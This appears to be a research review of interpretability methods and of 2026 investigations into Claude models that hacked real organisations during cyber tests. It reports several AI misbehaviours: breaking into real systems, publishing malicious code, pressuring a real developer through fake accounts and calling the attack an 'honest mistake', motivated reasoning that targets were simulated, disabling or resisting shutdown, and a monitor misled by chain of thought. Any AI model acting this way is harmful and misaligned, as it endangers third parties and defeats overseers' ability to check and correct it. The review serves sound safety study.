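The two groups differ more over how soon to use complicated tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The researchers tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that shutdown came first. The model could still have disabled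 the script, but it always complied. None of this required access to the model's activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Nanda and colleagues add that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Reading the chain of thought works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to inspect activations. Lindsey also says that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks but now concentrates on current safety problems, including investigations of real incidents. Anthropic has therefore moved towards the DeepMind team's priorities, while also finding more reason to inspect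 models' internals.

Others think both teams are giving up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that research judged by task performance will favor higher scores over understanding. It considers natural language autoencoders a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the verbalizer can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report.

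That may be a good argument about what researchers should study. But results on tasks with known answers are more useful to an outside party deciding whether to believe an audit, because they show how often the tool is wrong. A better understanding of how the tool works would also help that party if it showed when the tool was likely to fail.

### From planted faults to real ones

Auditors' success rate at finding planted faults applies to real faults only if the two kinds are similar. Nanda and colleagues support building models with a specific fault to study it, but warn that such models are artificial enough that researchers may end up studying quirks that do not generalize.

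The objective in the auditing game was unusually easy to put into words because the chatbot had learned it from documents that described it. A natural language autoencoder could produce text about "known reward model biases" because the chatbot already had that concept. A habit learned through trial and error may have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related concern about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other tools can detect it.

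A method that works on one planted fault may fail on another, or when it is put to a different use. In 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple probe, which looks for a particular direction in the activations, could detect when models with backdoors were about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same six questions as that probe and used it to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 other models. It worked no better than random directions. This does not refute the earlier result, because switching off a backdoor is a different task from detecting one.

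The best evidence in the other direction comes from unplanted faults in Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. In one conversation, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

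Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This search was an independent check because it could have found nothing, and its result did not depend on the autoencoder's descriptions being true. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

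In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a second method that traces how internal features influence an output supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A regulator who saw only the word "deception" in a report could have concluded that the deception was planned.

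These cases show that the tool can help people investigate real faults. They do not give a success rate, because the researchers selected them as case studies and nobody has a list of the faults the audit missed.

Outsiders can repeat some of this work. Anthropic has released an open copy of the auditing game's model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code and autoencoders for several open models. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Outsiders cannot use the released tools on Opus 4.6, because only Anthropic can access its activations.

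Even results that show up in the model's answers can be hard for outsiders to reproduce. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions of its activations to say "penalty" instead of "reward", turned the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random alterations. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that affected its choice. But the original behavior depended on small technical settings, and the researchers report that it does not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

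## Anthropic's 2026 cyber incidents: a model's stated belief taken as fact

In the auditing game, researchers could check any explanation against the objective they had planted. Anthropic had no known answer to check against in July 2026, when it had to explain why its models had broken into the systems of real organizations during security tests. It announced that the models had believed those systems were simulated, but withdrew that claim six weeks later.

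What the models believed affects what their developer should do. If a model sincerely believed that a real company was part of an exercise, the developer mainly needs to isolate its test environments properly. If the model had good evidence that the company was real and attacked it anyway, the developer also needs to change how it trains models.

### The July account

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes what the company found in tests run with Irregular, a contractor.

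The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the public internet. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation", and called this belief arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a test.

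This was based on the models' chain of thought, in which they often called the internet a simulation but also expressed doubts. Before Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

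Anthropic reported this passage and said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever it had believed. It still concluded that, in general, the models had mostly acted on a false belief. A day later, IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* described Claude as "believing the real systems it found were part of the exercise". Anthropic and then IntelliNews had repeated as fact what a model had written about itself, though nobody had tested it.

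A critic outside the company soon objected in an online forum that no reliable science can determine what a language model believes. The critic suspected that the models had adopted whatever belief allowed them to finish the task, and named three tests that Anthropic had not reported:

- examining the models' activations
- inserting a sentence such as "this looks like the real world" into the reasoning, to see whether the attack stopped
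- steering the activations towards the idea that the situation was real

The critic also rejected a comparison in the July account because the three models had faced different situations. Anthropic had noted that only its newest model stopped after recognizing a real target, and that this fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, though the company called for more testing. A fair comparison would put several models in the same situation.

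### What hint experiments had already shown

Researchers had known for years that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the choices in the examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported such biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern.

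Anthropic's own researchers ran a similar experiment in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. It worked as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning mentions the hint.

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

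Those models are now old, but newer ones also leave things out. In the odd-number experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 followed a hidden reward and never mentioned it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning, which suggests that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve.

Training can also make reasoning less informative. If a developer rewards or penalizes what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while its behavior stays the same. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it accidentally trained on chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. The company traced the fault to several misconfigurations and froze changes to its training environments for about a month in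 April to rebuild the system.

None of this shows that Mythos 5's reasoning was false. Hint experiments mostly reveal what models leave out of their reasoning, whereas Mythos 5 had stated that it was in a simulation. But the experiments did show that this statement needed to be tested by changing something in the model's situation and observing the effect.

### The withdrawal

On August 31, Anthropic partly revised its explanation, now blaming both poor operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It also said it had not fully established how far the models had worked out that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

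On September 9, Anthropic published a full assessment and withdrew the July claim. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said it believed. It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

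| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | They were part of a simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | It stopped |
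| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company's systems; in the most aggressive run it downloaded and changed user records | The company was real but belonged to the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's systems and read one person's information | They belonged to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic studied the early Opus 4.6 incident less closely and was less worried about it, partly because that model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task but a faulty command stopped it from doing so.

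The assessment uses four methods: reading the chain of thought, asking the model follow-up questions, examining its activations, and replaying edited transcripts. Most of the results below are about Mythos 5, whose behavior worried Anthropic most.

### Reading the reasoning again

Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Anthropic showed the outputs those actions returned, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them real. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

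So Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but did not do so during the run. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original model. The copies also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, and a model that trusted that instruction would reasonably hesitate to conclude that what it saw was real.

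A false instruction can excuse such a mistake for only so long, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model starts with a 1% belief that it is on the real internet, and each output is four times as likely to come from the real internet as from an ordinary simulation. After five such outputs, if they are independent, its belief should have risen to 91%:

P(real | five outputs) = (4⁵ × 0.01) / (4⁵ × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.91

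The model can avoid this conclusion by supposing that someone has built a perfect replica of the internet. Every output is then equally likely whether the internet is real or a replica, so the model's belief stays at 1% however many outputs it sees. The internal research model explicitly reached this hypothesis, and Mythos 5 wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". But hardly anyone could build such a replica for a test, and no ordinary evidence could count against the hypothesis.

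The internal model at least tested whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens and finding signs both ways. In its reasoning, it took 31% of this evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a separate copy that judged each piece alone did so for 66%. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays, so the original mistake was not a rare accident.

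The researchers also found five places where Mythos 5 saw a sign that it was on the real internet and noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. None came at a harmful step, so they are weak evidence of indifference to harm. But a more careful reading of the transcript in July could have revealed them.

Anthropic says this method is limited because models do not always write down everything that affects what they do. The hint experiments showed the same limit.

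### Asking the model

In the second method, the researchers cut the transcript off partway through, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted the test, and recorded the model's answers. They could repeat this at many points to track the model's stated view over the course of the test.

Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the malicious package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when Mythos 5 published the package, around action 1,400, although by then the model had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

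The figure then jumped to about 40% immediately after software replaced the earlier part of the transcript with a summary, as it does when a transcript grows too long. Nothing had changed in the outside world, so the model's stated view depended heavily on the text in its context. The long record of its own statements that everything was simulated may have kept the figure low until then.

When Anthropic instead described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgments of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The company takes this as a sign that Mythos 5 suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. But it also found that rewording a question often changed the answers, which it names as the method's main limitation. Separating the effect of privacy from the effect of new wording would require a reworded question that did not mention privacy.

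Another test challenged the model after it had admitted that its actions might cause harm. Mythos 5 once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Across all such cases, the model reverted to certainty 56% of the time when challenged and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic argues that two contradictory answers cannot both be honest reports of what the model believes. That holds only if the belief stayed the same between the answers, and the question itself may have changed it.

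Direct questions can also lead a model to agree too easily. The researchers told the internal model that it had explained away evidence of a real internet and asked whether this was biased. It conceded the point at least partly in every answer, and fully in 60% of them. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the real company's system, but when the researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. A model that gives way whenever someone presses it would answer like this too. The admissions are correct, but their frequency is weak evidence of what the models had worked out during the attacks.

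### Replaying edited transcripts

One transcript shows what a model did once. It cannot show whether the model would have done the same again, or which part of its situation mattered. Anthropic investigated both by resampling:

1. Cut the transcript just before a decision.
2. Edit something the model has read or written, or leave everything unchanged for comparison.
3. Let the model continue many times. Another Claude model invents the outside systems' replies when the continuation lasts several turns.
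4. Have a language model count how often the action under study occurs.

Even the unchanged replays weakened one of July's more encouraging findings, that the internal model had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company. Starting from the same moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an 82% chance of stopping within 300. If the same features of the transcript kept it going each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

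In the key experiment on Mythos 5, the researchers started from the point just before the model committed to publishing the package. They edited the preceding output to include either signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, or signs that it was fake.

| Version of the transcript | Wrote that the target might be real | Took out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|
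| Unedited | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs that the internet was real | 88% | About 45% |
| Signs that it was fake | Almost never | About 45% |

The signs changed what Mythos 5 wrote about the target, but not how often it acted. In one replay, it wrote that it seemed to be dealing with the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". At an earlier point, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, the rates also did not clearly differ between the three versions, ranging from about 74% to 89%.

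If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought no real people could be hurt, more evidence of a real target should have made it more cautious. This experiment tested the July account, because its result could have supported that account, though it did not. Rereading the sentence "this is a simulation" could never test the account, because a model that had talked itself into the idea would write the same words as one that was innocently mistaken.

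The upload did stop when the researchers added one line stating that the system was live on the public internet and was neither emulated nor a replica. With that line, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. The line worked where the certificates had not because it explicitly ruled out a replica. The internal model behaved similarly. When given only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it never attacked them but always looked for simulated ones.

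To test whether Mythos 5 was simply continuing what it had started, Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did.

The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, whose stated reason was that the company was real but had agreed to take part. If the model was acting on that reason, further proof that the company existed should not change its behavior, but a sign that permission was missing should. Both predictions held. Opus 4.7 kept engaging with the company's site in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of replays with a record showing that the business was years old. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was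 only reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Nobody had given permission, but the stated reason was still a fairly faithful account of what the model's behavior depended on.

These replays also have limits. The edits and invented replies may not resemble a real session closely enough. The replays also start partway through, so the model sees a record of earlier misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. Anthropic relied on language models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand.

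### The template lens

Anthropic also looked for signs that the models' activations did not match their words. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, and a newer tool, the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that typically come just before a chosen word.

The template lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It extends an earlier tool, the Jacobian lens, which can detect only concepts that the model writes as a single token. On a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens returned the fragment "black", while the template lens returned "blackmail".

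To build a template for the word "perhaps", researchers have Claude write short passages that break off just where "perhaps" would come next. They run the model on these passages and average its activations at the last position. They do the same for about 12,700 other common words. The template for a word w is

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average activation before the word w and μ is the average over all the passages. Σ records how much the activations vary, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Dividing by the variation gives more weight to numbers that rarely change.

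For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, which vary independently. Before "perhaps", they are 2 and 1 above average. Across all passages, the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. Ignoring the small correction, the template is (2/4, 1/1), or (0.5, 1). The second number counts twice as much as the first, although its raw difference was half as large, because it varies less across passages.

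The tool has known weaknesses. In tests on post-training transcripts, the ten highest-scoring templates included the word a model was about to write only 67% of the time. A few words also scored highly in many transcripts where they had no evident relevance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, tested a template lens on five openly available models, using puzzles whose solution depends on an unstated intermediate concept such as "black hole". The lens placed the right concept in its top ten for 21.7% of the puzzles on average, while two versions of the researchers' own method scored 36.6% and 54.5%. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method, on different models from Anthropic's, but the result is still a reason not to treat a template lens reading as a record of what a model was thinking.

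Anthropic found that in Mythos 5, templates for words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", were active at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable sentences. The model had not written any such words there. The difference could reflect unspoken doubt. It could also arise because people often write "probably" when they guess that something is simulated, so any sentence on the subject would make the template for that word more active.

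The autoencoder's descriptions gave a similar hint. For 44 (19%) of 234 actions at which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, a description suggested that something was real. Some of these descriptions are ambiguous. One that calls a payment page "real" may mean that the page loaded properly, not that the model privately concluded it was on the public internet.

In about 4% of the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic again offers an innocent explanation, that the descriptions may only summarize the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation and was likely to continue.

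The researchers found this signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the internal model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on anyway. As a check, they looked at answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. If these were only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, they would contain no signal about half the time even at the same rate of 10 in 210.

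Anthropic treats it as meaningful evidence when both tools point to the same concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some support for this, since a score based on the Jacobian lens matched the autoencoder's results on whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, with an AUC of 0.853. But the tools use the same activations, so they could both be wrong in the same way. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the Jacobian lens will be useful but limited, for instance for generating hypotheses during an audit. The template lens was similarly useful but limited here. Anthropic says that the results only "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's words and its internal state, and are inconclusive on their own.

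### Which evidence changed the conclusion

Anthropic says that it still trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This seems odd at first, since reading the chain of thought had misled it.

The comparisons did the most to overturn the July account. Tests on copies of Mythos 5 that saw each output alone showed that the model could recognize the evidence. The edited replays showed that its behavior hardly depended on ordinary signs of a real target. From the transcript alone, a reader could argue for either an honest mistake or a convenient one. The conclusion would be much the same without the activations.

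Elsewhere in the assessment, Anthropic says it is most confident in results that compare conditions, such as the replays, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of the comparison. The two statements are compatible if they concern different things. A replay can reliably show that an edit made no difference to a model's actions without showing what the model believed it was doing. The chain of thought gives a plain-language account of that belief, but the account may be wrong.

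But experience is a weak reason for trust. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment were also more comfortable with tools they knew, and they still accepted scrambled charts. Researchers become good at interpreting a model's reasoning only if they sometimes find out they were wrong, and most transcripts are never examined as closely as this one was.

Anthropic's automated monitor made the same mistake as the company's July report. The monitor looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, and it flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the user's turns, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The model's explanation had led the monitor to treat the actions as if nothing real was at stake.

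Monitors should still take a model's reasoning into account. Anthropic found that the same monitor would have caught the internal model, but only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. When given only the model's actions, the monitor flagged nothing. An admission in the chain of thought is good evidence because a model has little reason to invent one. A reassurance is much weaker evidence, since a model that is rationalizing will also produce it.

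### Error, bias or insincerity

Mythos 5's statements can still be read in three ways. It may have made a sincere error because its instructions were false. It may have reasoned in a biased way, accepting the idea of a simulation because that let it continue. Or it may have been insincere, concluding that the internet was real but writing the opposite.

| Result | Sincere error | Biased reasoning | Insincere statement |
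|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs look real singly but simulated in context | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| Signs of a real target change words but not actions | Hard to explain | Expected if the model was also reckless | Explains the actions but not the words |
| One unambiguous line stops the upload | Expected | Expected | Hard to explain |
| More admissions in "private" answers | Hard to explain | Possible | Expected |

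A sincere error explains the start of the run well. The instructions were false, realistic detail is normal in such exercises, and most of the environments developers use to train models are simulated. Anthropic suggests that this may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. But a sincere error doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept acting at the same rate after writing that its target might be real. The model also never systematically tested whether the target was real, even though its plan included searching for money on the internet, which is not a normal part of such an exercise.

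The private answers and the activations are weak evidence that the model was insincere, and other results count against it. A model trying to hide its knowledge would have no reason to write in 88% of the replays that the target might be real. Telling such a model what it already knew should also have made no difference. The unambiguous line may have removed the model's excuse rather than informed it, but then the model cared about having an excuse even in reasoning it had no particular reason to expect anyone to check. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and no attempt to conceal its actions.

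Biased reasoning together with recklessness best explains the behavior, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion. Mythos 5 seems to have accepted any interpretation that let it continue, until the evidence ruled them all out. It behaved similarly in about 0.025% of training episodes, excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because the environment was "a sandbox anyway". The training environments were in fact simulated, so the habit did no harm there and was easy to overlook.

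Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it regrets its choice of which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. One version was trained on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other, which employees found more usable. A later comparison scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8.

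The company also built simulated exercises modeled on the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In 76% of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, its reasoning treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both the systems and the people were real.

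This pattern suggests a model that needs a justification before it acts, but an honest model might behave the same way, since the exercises were simulated and the stated beliefs were correct. The results don't show whether the belief led to the action or the wish to act led to the belief. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

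### What "believed" could mean

Anthropic ends its assessment by asking what it means for a model to hold a belief, and admits that its own researchers sometimes disagreed. At least three things could count as a model's belief: the answer it gives when asked, what its activations represent, and what its actions depend on. The equivalents in people can also differ, but one can usually rely on them to roughly agree.

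Opus 4.7 acted consistently with what it said. It said it had permission, and it mostly held back when the researchers showed it that it did not have permission. "Opus 4.7 believed it had permission" is therefore a reasonable summary, even though it dropped that belief after a single follow-up question.

Mythos 5's words changed with the evidence while its actions stayed the same, and its answers about possible harm changed when software summarized its earlier work. It may have had no settled view for an interpretability tool to find. If training has taught a model to adopt convenient beliefs, its activations could accurately show that it "believes" it is in a simulation. This would not make its conduct any more innocent, because the fault lies in how it came to the belief.

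The replays also show that the text in a model's reasoning can strongly influence what the model does next, even if that text is not a reliable report of why it acts. When the researchers began the internal model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped in every replay. It stopped in 14% of replays after a neutral opening, and in none after a statement that the internet was simulated. Because the researchers wrote these openings, the experiment does not show that the model's own sentences had the same effect in the original run.

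"Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation" was a poor claim to publish, because nobody could say what evidence would disprove it. A better claim would have been "Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, and acted just as often when shown evidence that it was not", because both parts can be checked.

Outsiders can now check the first half because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which it had not done when it made its July claim. To check the second half, they would have to rerun Mythos 5 under similar conditions, without its usual cyber safeguards, and they would need its activations to check the template lens and autoencoder results. Anthropic has agreed to give the evaluation organization METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation.

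## Two outside checks on Anthropic's account: the UK AI Security Institute and METR

In its September assessment, Anthropic investigated its own models. In October 2026, two outside organizations published checks on related claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined another incident involving Claude Mythos 5. METR reviewed Anthropic's broader claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting in ways the company did not intend.

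### An attack on a real software developer

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the test conditions were deliberately permissive. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, as in the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, but AISI had connected them to the internet on purpose. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI also had not told the models to stay offline.

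Across 122 runs of seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there owned by a real developer with no connection to the test, submitted a malicious change, and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When another person warned that the change was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The developer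 never accepted the change, and AISI found no real harm.

Some exercises were also faulty because their instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack that network.

In early August, Axios quoted AISI's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", a question AISI left open until someone could test it. Five days before that report, Anthropic had already announced what its models believed in the other incidents.

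### What AISI and Anthropic could inspect

Both organizations published their analyses on October 23. AISI summarized its analysis in a blog post (AISI, 2026) and gave the details in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

AISI could read the full chain of thought of every model it studied, including OpenAI's, and could run the models without their cyber safeguards. It did not have detailed information about how the companies had trained them. Its evidence comes from the models' reasoning, their answers to questions, and replays of the incident. Anthropic built Mythos 5, so it can also examine the model's training data and activations.

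A few researchers at Anthropic and AISI could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. The two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so agreement between their reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would have been. Both organizations also had something at stake, since Anthropic had made the model and AISI had run the test that let it reach a real person. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a further review.

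### Replaying the attack with more and more warnings

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that replaces the earlier part of a long transcript, which changes what the model appears to have learned so far. Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. Stop the transcript just before Mythos 5 submits the malicious code, and have the software summarize it.
2. Replace misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" for a real person, with neutral ones.
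3. Add up to 16 clarifications, which suggest or state that the developer is a real person outside the test and that the internet is real.
4. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns with invented replies from outside systems, as in Anthropic's replays.
5. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask it directly about the developer and the limits of the task.

They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for 225 runs per model. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model harmed the developer, tried to, or prepared to.

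With about four clarifications about the victim, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, so the experiment detected no effect of these facts on its behavior. A direct order had a large effect, as Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 runs when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

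This is worse than Anthropic's result for the earlier incident, where one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its malicious package. Two differences might explain this: AISI put its clarifications in a summary of the model's own work, and its definition of an attack includes preparation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on a task would often come from the user or the system's instructions. A model might reasonably give a stray line in a summary less weight, but it is hard to see why it would disregard 16 such lines.

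Five of the other six models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

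XenoSpectrum, comparing the two October reports, describes a related pattern in which models that recognized the harm early attacked less, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

### Why Mythos 5 called the developer simulated

When the researchers asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the developer was part of the exercise and gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of reason they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. The table gives four examples.

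| Reason Mythos 5 gave | Share of its answers | Why it does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for Claude | 90% | Human developers often use Claude to write code |
| The developer's profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | Human developers often do this |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the developer was the solution |
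| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", and that the motive was to complete the task. They argue that a lack of ability does not explain its invalid reasons, because less capable Anthropic models produced fewer of them. They add that these reasons always supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

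The second argument is weaker than it looks because the developer was real, so a model arguing for that conclusion had plenty of valid evidence and little need for bad arguments. A better test would use a simulated developer, in a task that the model could complete only by treating the developer as real. If Mythos 5 then produced bad arguments for the developer being real, its errors would favor the conclusion it needed to complete the task, and a general readiness to suspect a simulation would not explain them.

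Another result supports the researchers' conclusion more directly. In the runs with 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 about the developer after every turn. The further it got with the attack, the more often it said the developer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

They also consider whether Mythos 5's alignment training works better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, which would explain why the model gave the right answer when asked and then attacked anyway. Both explanations could be true, and AISI could not test either one properly without information about the training.

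Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its report. That description also fits motivated reasoning, since a model can deceive a person it has conveniently classified as simulated. Anthropic had already found biased reasoning in Mythos 5 in September. AISI's result supports that diagnosis in a second incident with a different set-up.

Mythos 5 often did not address harm. Between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An evaluator who searched the chain of thought for bad intent would have found nothing relevant in many of the other runs.

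Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to mistake real work for a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal work traffic.

### Newer models: better training or better at spotting tests?

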